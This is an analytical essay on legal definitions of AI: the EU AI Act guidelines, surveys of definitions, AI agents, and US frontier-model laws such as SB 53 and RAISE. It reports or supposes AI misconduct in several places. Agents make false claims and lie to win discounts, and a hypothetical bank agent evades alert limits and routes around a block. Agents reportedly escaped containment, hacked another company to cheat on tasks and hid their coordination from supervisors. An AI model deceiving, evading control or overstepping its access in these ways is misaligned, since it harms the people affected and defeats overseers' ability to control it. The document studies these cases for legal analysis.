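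Almost any program meets this condition. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Weitzel gives the example of a user telling a computer to display a picture of a dog. The user doesn't choose the colour of each of the two million pixels, so the computer has some independence. Weitzel suggests requiring "substantial" autonomy, or naming the decision that concerns the legislature, such as "autonomy over termination" in a rule about employment. The second suggestion seems better, because an inspector can find out whether a manager or a program fired someone, while lawyers would argue at length over what "substantial" means.

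The Commission also says that a system's capacity to infer is what makes it autonomous. If so, the autonomy condition excludes very little beyond what the word "infers" already excludes. The Act's phrase about adaptiveness excludes nothing, since it says only that a system "may" adapt after deployment.

### "Explicit or implicit objectives"

Explicit objectives are goals that a developer encodes directly, such as a cost function for the system to minimise. Implicit objectives are goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. The Commission accepts that implicit objectives may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. This way of identifying goals is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it doesn't require anyone to show that the system wants anything.

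The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its "intended purpose", which is the use its provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

This distinction matters most when a system goes wrong. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and Weitzel points out that it would exclude a rogue system pursuing some other goal. The law would then stop applying just when people had lost control of the system. Weitzel thinks the revised wording has the same flaw, because an implicit objective is one that the explicit objective suggests or implies.

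That is a reasonable reading of the dictionary, but the Commission's reading is broader. Under it, if a purchasing agent has learned to win discounts by lying, an observer can deduce that goal from its emails, and the agent is still an AI system even though nobody gave it the goal. Weitzel prefers the wording of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which refers to "a given set of objectives", though lawyers could still dispute who gave them.

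### "Infers"

In ordinary English, to infer something is to reach a conclusion by reasoning. Weitzel argues that this leaves legislators with two bad options. If inference requires a conscious experience of reasoning, the law covers nothing, because there is no evidence that any machine has that experience. If inference only requires turning an input into new information, then a mercury thermometer infers the temperature and a sundial infers the time.

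The Commission judges whether a system infers by how people built it. A system infers if its developers used machine learning, where the system learns from data how to achieve an objective, or logic- and knowledge-based methods, where it draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts encoded. It does not infer if it only executes operations according to rules that people wrote. An inspector could largely determine whether a system infers from the engineers' records, without a theory of reasoning.

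Weitzel objects to the Act's explanation that inference "transcends basic data processing". Turing showed that a very simple machine, which reads and changes symbols on a paper tape, can carry out any computation if it has the right rules. A large language model is therefore a large amount of basic data processing, and Weitzel concludes that the Act's distinction is incoherent.

This is right about computation, but it is a weaker objection to the Commission's test. A paper-tape machine running a spam filter would still contain numbers learned from emails, and one running a payroll program would contain rules that an accountant wrote. The two differ in where their rules came from, and Turing's result doesn't affect that.

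The Commission's exceptions are a bigger problem. It excludes some systems as too simple even though it accepts that they can infer. These include traditional methods such as linear and logistic regression, which fit a line or curve to past data. The Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system is simple enough to exclude. It also counts a medical program based on doctors' rules as AI, but excludes a chess program that uses chess players' hand-written rules to judge positions. The chess program searches through possible moves, and the Commission lists search among the techniques that count as AI.

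A company would find it hard to derive a general principle from these examples, so the guidelines do poorly on Schuett's requirement of precision. The Commission also explains one exclusion by saying that the systems don't adjust their "decision making models in an intelligent way", which reintroduces the word the definition was supposed to explain.

### A spreadsheet, a spam filter and an agent

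Suppose the company buying sodas uses three programs. A spreadsheet formula flags any supplier that charges more than $1.35. A spam filter trained on emails that staff had labelled moves junk out of the inbox. An AI agent negotiates with suppliers and places orders.

| Condition | Spreadsheet formula | Spam filter | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some autonomy | Arguably, since it works out each flag unaided | Yes | Yes |
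| An objective | Arguably, to find expensive suppliers | Yes, to sort mail with few errors | Yes, to buy cheaply |
| Infers | No, because a person wrote the rule | Yes, because it learned from examples | Yes, because it runs on a trained model |
| Output that affects its environment | Yes, a flag | Yes, it moves emails | Yes, messages and orders |
| AI system under the guidelines | No | Yes | Yes |

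"Infers" is the only condition that clearly separates the three. The Commission gives ordinary spreadsheet software as an example outside the definition and an email spam detector as an example inside it.

Small changes to a system can make it less certain whether it counts as AI. If an accountant adds a trend line to a spreadsheet to predict next month's soda price, the spreadsheet learns from data, but probably only by the simple kind of regression that the Commission excludes. If engineers build a spam filter with logistic regression, the Commission's example of a spam filter suggests that it is AI, but the Commission's treatment of logistic regression suggests that it isn't.

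The purchasing agent is an easy case, and the guidelines give "decides" a practical meaning. According to the Commission, a system that outputs a decision produces a result in its surroundings without human intervention. The agent therefore decides if its orders go straight to the supplier, but only recommends if a manager has to approve every order. In everyday use the word describes a mind, but a regulator can apply it in this sense by checking whether a person has to approve the orders.

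Being classified as an AI system also has modest consequences in the EU. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the duties depend on further conditions, such as use in a high-risk field. Wrongly classifying a spam filter as AI therefore has little effect on its owner. The same definition would do far more harm in a law that imposed duties on every AI system.

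### One hundred definitions

Weitzel's article, published in the *Wayne Law Review*, also surveys how widely such wording has spread. It covers 100 documents from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, which Weitzel found through news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches. Each document had to deal specifically with AI and have been adopted by a government or international body. Weitzel coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped words with similar meanings, so that "learning" and "adapting" count as one element.

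Autonomy or decision-making was the most common element, appearing in 54 documents. Learning or adapting appeared in 46, imitation of some human attribute in 36, objectives in 33, and inference or reasoning in 31. Excluding the 32 documents that had no definition, roughly four-fifths mentioned autonomy or decisions. Weitzel found that definitions requiring a system to imitate humans were less likely than others to mention its outputs, which reflects an old disagreement among researchers about whether intelligence is a matter of thinking or acting.

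Weitzel's best-known finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator, or even a sundial. This is one scholar's literal reading, not a court ruling. Official guidance can narrow a definition considerably, as the Commission did when it excluded ordinary spreadsheets. But most jurisdictions have no comparable guidelines, so companies there have to start from the text of the law to determine whether their software is covered.

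About a third of the documents don't define AI. They include the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration, in which governments stated shared aims at AI summits. These declarations impose no duties, so they don't need a definition. The omission matters more in binding rules, and Weitzel found some that don't define AI, including in China, although this may be deliberate, to leave officials some discretion.

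Weitzel is as worried about the word "system" as about any of the mental-sounding ones. It appears in 48 of the documents, and none of them defines it. Suppose an app for hiring outdoor workers, a high-risk use in the EU, uses a weather app to estimate how many people to hire. If everything necessary for the hiring app counts as part of the system, the weather app's developer could have to comply with recruitment rules.

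*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers and reviewed over 80 official and technical documents, found that most regulatory definitions derive from the OECD's work, and that successive changes to the OECD's wording made the boundary between AI models and AI systems less clear. That boundary can determine who goes to prison. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had elicited the material.

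Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the purchasing agent's instructions and email access belong to the system, so two companies could use the same model and be responsible for very different agents.

### Four families of definitions

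Weitzel analyzed definitions word by word. In the Aspen Digital handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) instead trace how definitions derive from one another. They find that nearly every existing or proposed legal definition of AI comes from one of four families, although drafters often mix them.

The OECD family of definitions describes AI by what a system can do. Another family began with the US defence authorisation act of 2018, which lists five alternative descriptions of AI. One is a system "designed to think or act like a human", and others refer to perception, cognition, planning and reasoning. Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on the act, explains that the Department of Defense needed a shared vocabulary for planning and budgets, and chose a comprehensive definition over a precise one. That makes sense for a budget, where an overly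 broad definition mostly means some extra projects count as AI.

However, US lawmakers adopt this definition by reference more often than any other, including in laws with quite different aims. Its description of AI as designed to act like a human would cover some very weak programs, such as ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. ELIZA imitated a therapist by looking for keywords and giving stock replies, and Weitzel notes that its whole script fitted on a page and a half. A powerful system that does nothing in a human way would have to qualify under one of the other four descriptions.

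A third family comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that never became law. It covers "automated decision systems" based on how their decisions affect people, whatever technology they use. The fourth family deals with general-purpose AI. It includes the EU's rules for general-purpose models and the US state laws on frontier models, which rely heavily on computing thresholds to determine which models they cover.

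The release of ChatGPT in 2022 tested how durable these approaches are. Adams and colleagues report that it led drafters to modify definitions based on capabilities, including the OECD's, so that they clearly covered systems that generate text and images. The definitions based on decisions needed no update. This is decent evidence for setting a law's scope by what happens to people. However, a rule about consequential decisions probably doesn't cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because nobody is using it to decide anything.

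According to the handbook, which draws on interviews with legislative staff, drafters often copy a whole definition but leave out the accompanying terms that limited it, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision". US agencies also have less power than they used to have to fix such definitions by interpreting them. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A US agency could publish guidelines like the Commission's, but a judge would not have to defer to them.

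### Do agents "reason" and "decide"?

Few of these definitions mention AI agents, so officials have described agents mainly in guidance. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven texts with the technical documentation of six companies that develop agents, and found fault with all of them. The texts include the AI Act and NIST's risk framework, but also an academic proposal and a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

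Their most frequent complaint is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental abilities to software. A report for the European Commission describes agents that "make judgment calls and weigh tradeoffs", and the government of New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Osmond and Jego reply that a language model only predicts the next piece of text, and that separate software turns this text into actions. They fear that regulators who believe machines exercise judgement will try to supervise that judgement and neglect what an engineer can inspect, such as which databases the agent can open and whether it can send payments.

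The practical advice is good because permissions are written down and an inspector can read them. The argument about words is weaker. Explaining how a model produces text does not show that it isn't reasoning, any more than describing neurons shows that people aren't. A word like "decide" is harmless if the law gives it an observable meaning, as the Commission did. Osmond and Jego themselves say that no major statute or treaty contains a binding definition of agentic AI, so much of the wording they criticise does not yet trigger any duty.

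The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, warned that agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego say this can happen only if the developer failed to set adequate access controls, because an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded by the system prompt" (its standing instructions), its permissions and the code around it.

Current agents have looser limits than that. Claude Opus 5.5 in Andon Labs' vending test and the bidders that Ying and colleagues studied all made false claims that nobody had told them to make. They were allowed to send messages, so they could do this without breaking through any access control. An agent with legitimate access to customers' addresses could similarly find a new use for them. Permissions also fail if the agent can find and exploit a flaw in the software that enforces them.

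Osmond and Jego could blame every such case on inadequate controls, but then no behaviour could count against their claim. They also contradict that claim elsewhere. They criticise the AI Act on the grounds that the developer can't foresee an agent's intermediate steps, and they object to a proposal for agents that check their own plans against treaties because prompting a model is not a structural constraint. Both points seem right, and they imply that the model will usually follow the system prompt but is not forced to.

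Their criticism of words like "learn" and "remember" has a similar problem. They explain that a deployed agent normally runs on a model whose parameters no longer change, and that its "memory" is stored text that other software feeds back to it. They conclude that a law requiring recertification whenever an agent learns would apply to a system that "has not changed at all". But Ying and colleagues' Qwen bidder won several times as often after rewriting its strategy once. A regulator concerned with what agents can do should want to know about a change of that size, whether it is stored in the model's parameters or in text.

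Osmond and Jego are more convincing about guidance that reserves the term "agentic AI" for groups of agents working together, as the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* and the European Data Protection Supervisor do. The number of agents would be a poor trigger because a single agent that can write to a company's live database may be far more dangerous than ten that only send each other messages.

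### Whether the EU definition already covers agents

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) think the AI Act needs no definition of an agent. The legislature chose to regulate systems by function so that it would not have to amend the Act for each new design. In their view, an agent meets every part of the Act's existing definition of an AI system. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks for approval at each step and one that never asks. Adaptiveness covers an agent that adjusts its behaviour using stored memories, and influence on an environment covers sending emails and making payments.

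Osmond and Jego object that autonomy doesn't come in levels. They consider agents different in kind from ordinary chatbots, because a chatbot answers once, whereas an agent runs in a loop, acting, observing the result and acting again. The loop does matter, but agents that run in loops still differ in how often a person has to approve their actions, and the law can take account of both differences.

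Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions may only have to meet transparency rules, even if both run on the same model. They therefore advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That list is close to what Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine, and making it doesn't require rewriting the definition.

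The two papers also disagree about responsibility. Osmond and Jego imagine a company that takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They say the Act has no clear way to assign liability for what follows, because it separates the "provider" who built the model from the "deployer" who uses it. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act treats the model and the agent as separate, each with its own provider. On their reading, the company would be the agent's provider as well as its deployer, which answers much of the objection.

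An agent can be covered by the EU AI Act's definition and still be unable to comply. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. The agent's provider is still bound by those requirements and cannot meet them through paperwork. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

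## Frontier AI laws: computing power, dangerous capabilities and "if committed by a human"

US state laws on frontier models avoid much of the argument about what counts as AI by starting with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which an engineer can check. But the laws must also describe the disasters that developers should guard against, and for some of these the drafters compared the model with a human criminal.

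### Four versions of one clause

An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, already contained the comparison. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the bill as it stood that March. Developers would have had to decide whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning it could enable certain severe harms that would be much harder to cause without it. One of these harms was a model acting autonomously and causing $500 million or more in losses through "conduct that would be criminal if done by a human".

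The word "criminal" can cover acts committed without intent. US federal law makes it a crime to ship mislabelled medicine even by honest mistake, so a model that mislabelled enough medicine could have met the condition. Before passing the bill, the legislature limited the clause to crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. New York's legislature used the same limit in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025. The AGORA archive of AI laws includes the text as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

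California's second attempt, SB 53, lists four crimes instead (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026. New York amended RAISE in March 2026 to follow California's wording, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 1047, March 2024 draft | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
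|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause helps define | A hazardous capability | A critical harm | A catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk |
| Human involvement | Model acts "autonomously" | "No meaningful human intervention" | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | As in SB 53 |
| Crimes | Any | Penal-law crimes requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or soliciting or aiding them | "Murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" | As in SB 53 |
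| Size of harm | At least $500 million | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | As in SB 53 |

The last column relies on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm alert reporting that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, leaves extortion out of its summary of the New York list.

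A developer can check four offences more easily than a whole penal code, but a short list leaves gaps. Suppose a model running a chemical plant starts a fire that destroys $2 billion of property and hurts nobody. That might be arson, which would have counted under RAISE as passed but is not one of California's four crimes. In California, the fire would count only if it was also a cyberattack or if the model had evaded someone's control, which the definition covers separately.

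The wording about oversight could also be disputed. If an employee glanced at the plant's dashboard once a night, the developer could argue that a human was supervising the model, so the clause doesn't apply. That argument should fail if the glance could not have stopped anything, but the word "meaningful" is vague enough to allow the developer to make it.

### An agent takes $1.2 billion

Suppose a bank lets an agent built on a frontier model move money between accounts to earn interest. With nobody supervising, the agent transfers $1.2 billion from customers' accounts to an overseas exchange, and the bank can't get it back. The loss exceeds $1 billion and comes from a single incident, so the remaining question is whether a human who did this would have committed theft.

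Theft requires intent to deprive the owner of the money, and nobody at the bank or the developer had that intent. The clause can be read in two ways.

On the first reading, the words "if committed by a human" supply the missing intent. A court would imagine a thief performing the agent's outward acts and find that taking other people's money without permission is theft. On the second reading, the court would look for facts from which a jury would infer intent if a bank clerk had done the same. For example, the agent's records might show that it had read whose money it was. It might also have split the sum into 12,000 transfers of $100,000 each to stay below the bank's alert limit, then found another route when the bank's software blocked the first.

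The readings give different results if the agent merely confused two account numbers.

| | Agent confused two account numbers | Agent split up the transfers and got around a block |
|---|---|---|
| Clause supplies the intent | Theft | Theft |
| Court looks for the behavioural equivalent | Not theft | Theft |

The second reading fits the words better. A clerk who mistypes an account number has not committed theft, so the agent's mistake would not "constitute the crime" if a human had made it. Under the first reading, where the clause supplies the intent, almost any fatal accident involving a model could also count as murder, because the outward acts in a murder and a fatal accident can be identical.

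The second reading doesn't require a court to decide whether the agent has a mind, because the intent belongs to an imaginary human. But the court must interpret the agent's actions as if a human had taken them, which can mislead. A clerk who deletes the transfer log is probably hiding something, while an agent might delete it because someone told it to save disk space. The investigator would need to know the agent's instructions as well as its actions.

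However, the first reading is more practical for reporting. Under SB 53, the model's developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It may take months to establish whether the transfers were a mistake, so a developer that adopted the second reading could decide that it had nothing to report yet, even though the state would presumably want to know about the missing $1.2 billion sooner.

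Filing a report is a modest burden and does not require a judgment about the agent's guilt. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.1% of the missing money. The customers would have to sue under other laws, such as AB 316, which stops defendants in California from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

Other parts of the definition could decide the case before anyone argues about intent. If the bank recovered $250 million, the loss would be $950 million, below the threshold. A fall in the bank's share price would not count towards the total, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value. The risk must also have been "foreseeable", so the developer could argue that nobody would have expected this. If the agent had broken into the accounts rather than using access the bank gave it, its conduct would probably be a cyberattack, which counts without any comparison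 with a human.

### "Evading the control" and "deceptive techniques"

A catastrophic risk can also come from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". People normally use "evade" for something done on purpose, such as a driver speeding away from the police, and would not use it for a truck whose brakes have failed.

To prove evasion, an investigator would first have to show that there was a control, such as a stop command or a sealed test environment, and that the model had information about it. The best further evidence would be that the model changed its behaviour to get around the control, for example by copying itself to another machine after receiving the stop command. If the model kept running because the stop command never arrived, that would be a failure of the control rather than evasion.

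SB 53 also requires developers to report a "loss of control" of a model that causes death or bodily injury, a phrase that applies whether or not the model intended to escape control. Drafters who wanted to remove the mental element from "evading" could have replaced it with "loss of control".

New York's version may be harder to apply. As Wiley quotes it, a model must evade control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Since this phrase is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, the definition would be circular.

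"Deceptive techniques" appear in the list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report. A model's deception counts under SB 53 if it meets all of these conditions:

- The model used the techniques against its developer, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The way it happened demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

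A real incident shows how these laws would work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

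The messages are unusually good evidence, because investigators rarely find a human fraudster telling an accomplice in writing that they are both breaking the rules. Even without the messages, an investigator could compare what the agents reported to their supervisors with logs that the agents could not edit. Any discrepancy would be evidence of a deceptive technique, whatever went on inside the model.

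The second condition depends on what OpenAI designed the exercise to do. The incident is exempt if engineers wanted to see whether agents would deceive their supervisors, but not if they wanted to measure something else and the deception was a surprise. This is a question about human intentions, which a test plan written beforehand would largely settle. The third condition is the weakest part of the definition because the developer is the first to judge how much the incident increased the risk, and has a reason to judge the increase small.

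RAISE as passed in 2025 would have covered such an incident more easily. Its "safety incidents" included a model autonomously doing something that no user had asked for, and the critical failure of technical controls. In both cases, the incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An investigator could establish either kind of incident without proving deception. New York later replaced that list with the one in California's SB 53, where legislators had already narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. If a model steals its own weights (the numbers that training produces) and nobody is injured, the incident is therefore not reportable under the weights category, though it might be under the deception category.

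### Who has to comply

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy for dangerous capability, and later training counts towards it. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model during the second stage. The law firm Cooley warns developers about this effect in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

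A small company that slightly adjusts another company's frontier model should not become a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". "Intends" is a mental-state term, but it describes the developer, and an inspector can check it against chip orders and data centre contracts.

Earlier drafts also covered some models below the computing-power threshold. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 included models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as those above the threshold on common benchmarks. RAISE as passed included models made by distillation, in which developers use a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model cost over $5 million in computing power. SB 53 has neither provision, and New York dropped its distillation provision. A distilled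 model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is now outside both laws even if it performs as well as the larger model.

New York also dropped a cost condition, which was probably an improvement. As passed, RAISE applied only if the computing power used to train a model cost more than $100 million at market prices. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations cost just over $100 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost about $50 million and the model would be exempt, although it would be just as dangerous.

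Both states reserve their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. Revenue is a fairly good guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but a poor one to how dangerous their models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train the most capable model in the world and have only the lighter duties.

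### Capability thresholds that companies write

Dangerous capabilities no longer determine who is covered, but they still affect what covered developers must do. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to set its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, test its models against them, describe its precautions and comply with what it has published. The California Assembly committee notes that the law prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

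The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 was far stricter. Before training began, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, including one that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. A developer that could not exclude it had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down. The draft put the burden of proof on developers and required them to predict the abilities of a model that did not exist yet, which may be impossible.

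The potential penalties also differed. Under that draft, California could have fined a developer up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation. If that cost was $400 million, the maximum fine would have been $40 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. New York reduced its maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

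A company can also change its thresholds. It must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but it does not need the state to agree with the justification. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) describes how much can depend on a company's internal arrangements. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had dismantled the team that assessed whether models had reached such thresholds. OpenAI may have moved the work to other staff, but an outsider would struggle to find out whether the new arrangement is as strict as the old one.

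Honesty about the framework is easier to enforce. RAISE as passed banned developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements, so the attorney general would have had to prove what someone at the company knew. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excludes those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but unreasonable belief is therefore not enough, which makes the company's test records the most important evidence.

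Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but may not be able to determine whether those tests were the right ones.

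### Changing the numbers

Computing thresholds become outdated quickly, so each law needs a way to update them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make those changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power.

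New York gives officials more power. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can issue regulations and add reporting requirements, and from 2028 it can recommend updates to the law in its annual report. Officials can't normally replace a number that the legislature wrote into a statute, so changing the 10^26 threshold probably still requires a legislative vote.

Every year, California officials will review the parts of the law that are easy to measure, but not "catastrophic risk". The phrase "evading the control" and the comparison with a human criminal will stand as written until a court interprets them or the legislature revisits them.

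The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, but the provider can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the rules could cover the distilled model that both US states' laws leave out.

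| | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Effect of crossing it | Model is covered | Model is covered | Presumption that the provider can rebut |
| Can officials add a model below it? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Who can change the number | Legislature | Probably only the legislature | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

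"High-impact capabilities" is a durable trigger because it adjusts as the technology advances, so officials don't have to decide now what a dangerous model will look like in 2030. But a provider can't tell from its own tests whether its model qualifies, since that depends on what competitors have released. A model could also drop out of the definition because a rival released a better one, even though the model itself is no safer. The fixed presumption reduces both problems by giving providers a number to plan around.

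### A ban on what a system could do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies much more heavily on capability. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. It also qualifies if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

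The first definition compares machines with humans without specifying which humans. Current models match an average adult on a broad range of written tasks, so they could qualify by that standard, but probably not if the standard is the best specialist in every field. The second definition is clearer about the danger but very hard to test, since nobody can run a realistic trial of overthrowing a government. An expert would have to infer whether a model could do it from tests of smaller abilities, such as hacking and persuasion.

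The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these characteristics and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

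Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and get around restrictions to hack into computers. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly accelerate", but a system that automates research would qualify no matter how much it speeds the research up.

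The capacity to deceive is even broader, since any model that writes fluent English has it. The bill covers deception that a system could carry out against anyone, with no minimum success rate or size of harm, whereas SB 53's "deceptive techniques" refer to something a model did to its developer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, but both positions are hard to reconcile with a trigger that nearly every chatbot would meet.

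The sponsors might accept some of this breadth, because they also want to pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. A pause can use a rough definition for a year or two, but the definition matters more when people can go to prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports sentences of up to 20 years in some cases, and *Reason* notes that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations.

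To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would want evidence of what a developer had learned about its model, most obviously the developer's own test results. A developer that tested thoroughly and published the results could therefore be easier to convict than one that tested little, unless the law also required testing.

In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That would remove the problem with chatbots, but Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term once and does not define it. Schuett's definition would not help much, because it arguably covers even a spam filter. A usable ban would need a measurable limit, perhaps on how much of the research an AI does without people.

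Other federal proposals give regulators more discretion. A September 2025 Senate bill, available on congress.wiki, would set up a testing programme to help Congress assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or exceed human oversight. Because the bill treats superintelligence as a subject for research, it can work without a precise definition of the term. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI.

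Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals, none of them law, that would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This reverses the usual role of intent, since a developer could not escape liability by showing that it did not intend the action.

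### Enforcement so far

The public can't yet tell how often developers report incidents under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary until January 2027. The summary will combine the reports and remove names, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not whether the escape of OpenAI's agents was one of them. New York's first summary is due in 2028.

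This secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a detailed report could show attackers how to repeat an incident, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how developers interpret "deceptive techniques". If a company decides that an incident did not materially increase catastrophic risk and doesn't report it, the state will probably find out only from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company's own publications. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing such risks if they report violations, but the amended RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

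The EU may test its rules in public sooner. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

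The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts this testing outside the AI Act. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is put on the market or into service. If the escaped agents ran on unreleased models, the companies can say that their work fell under this exemption.

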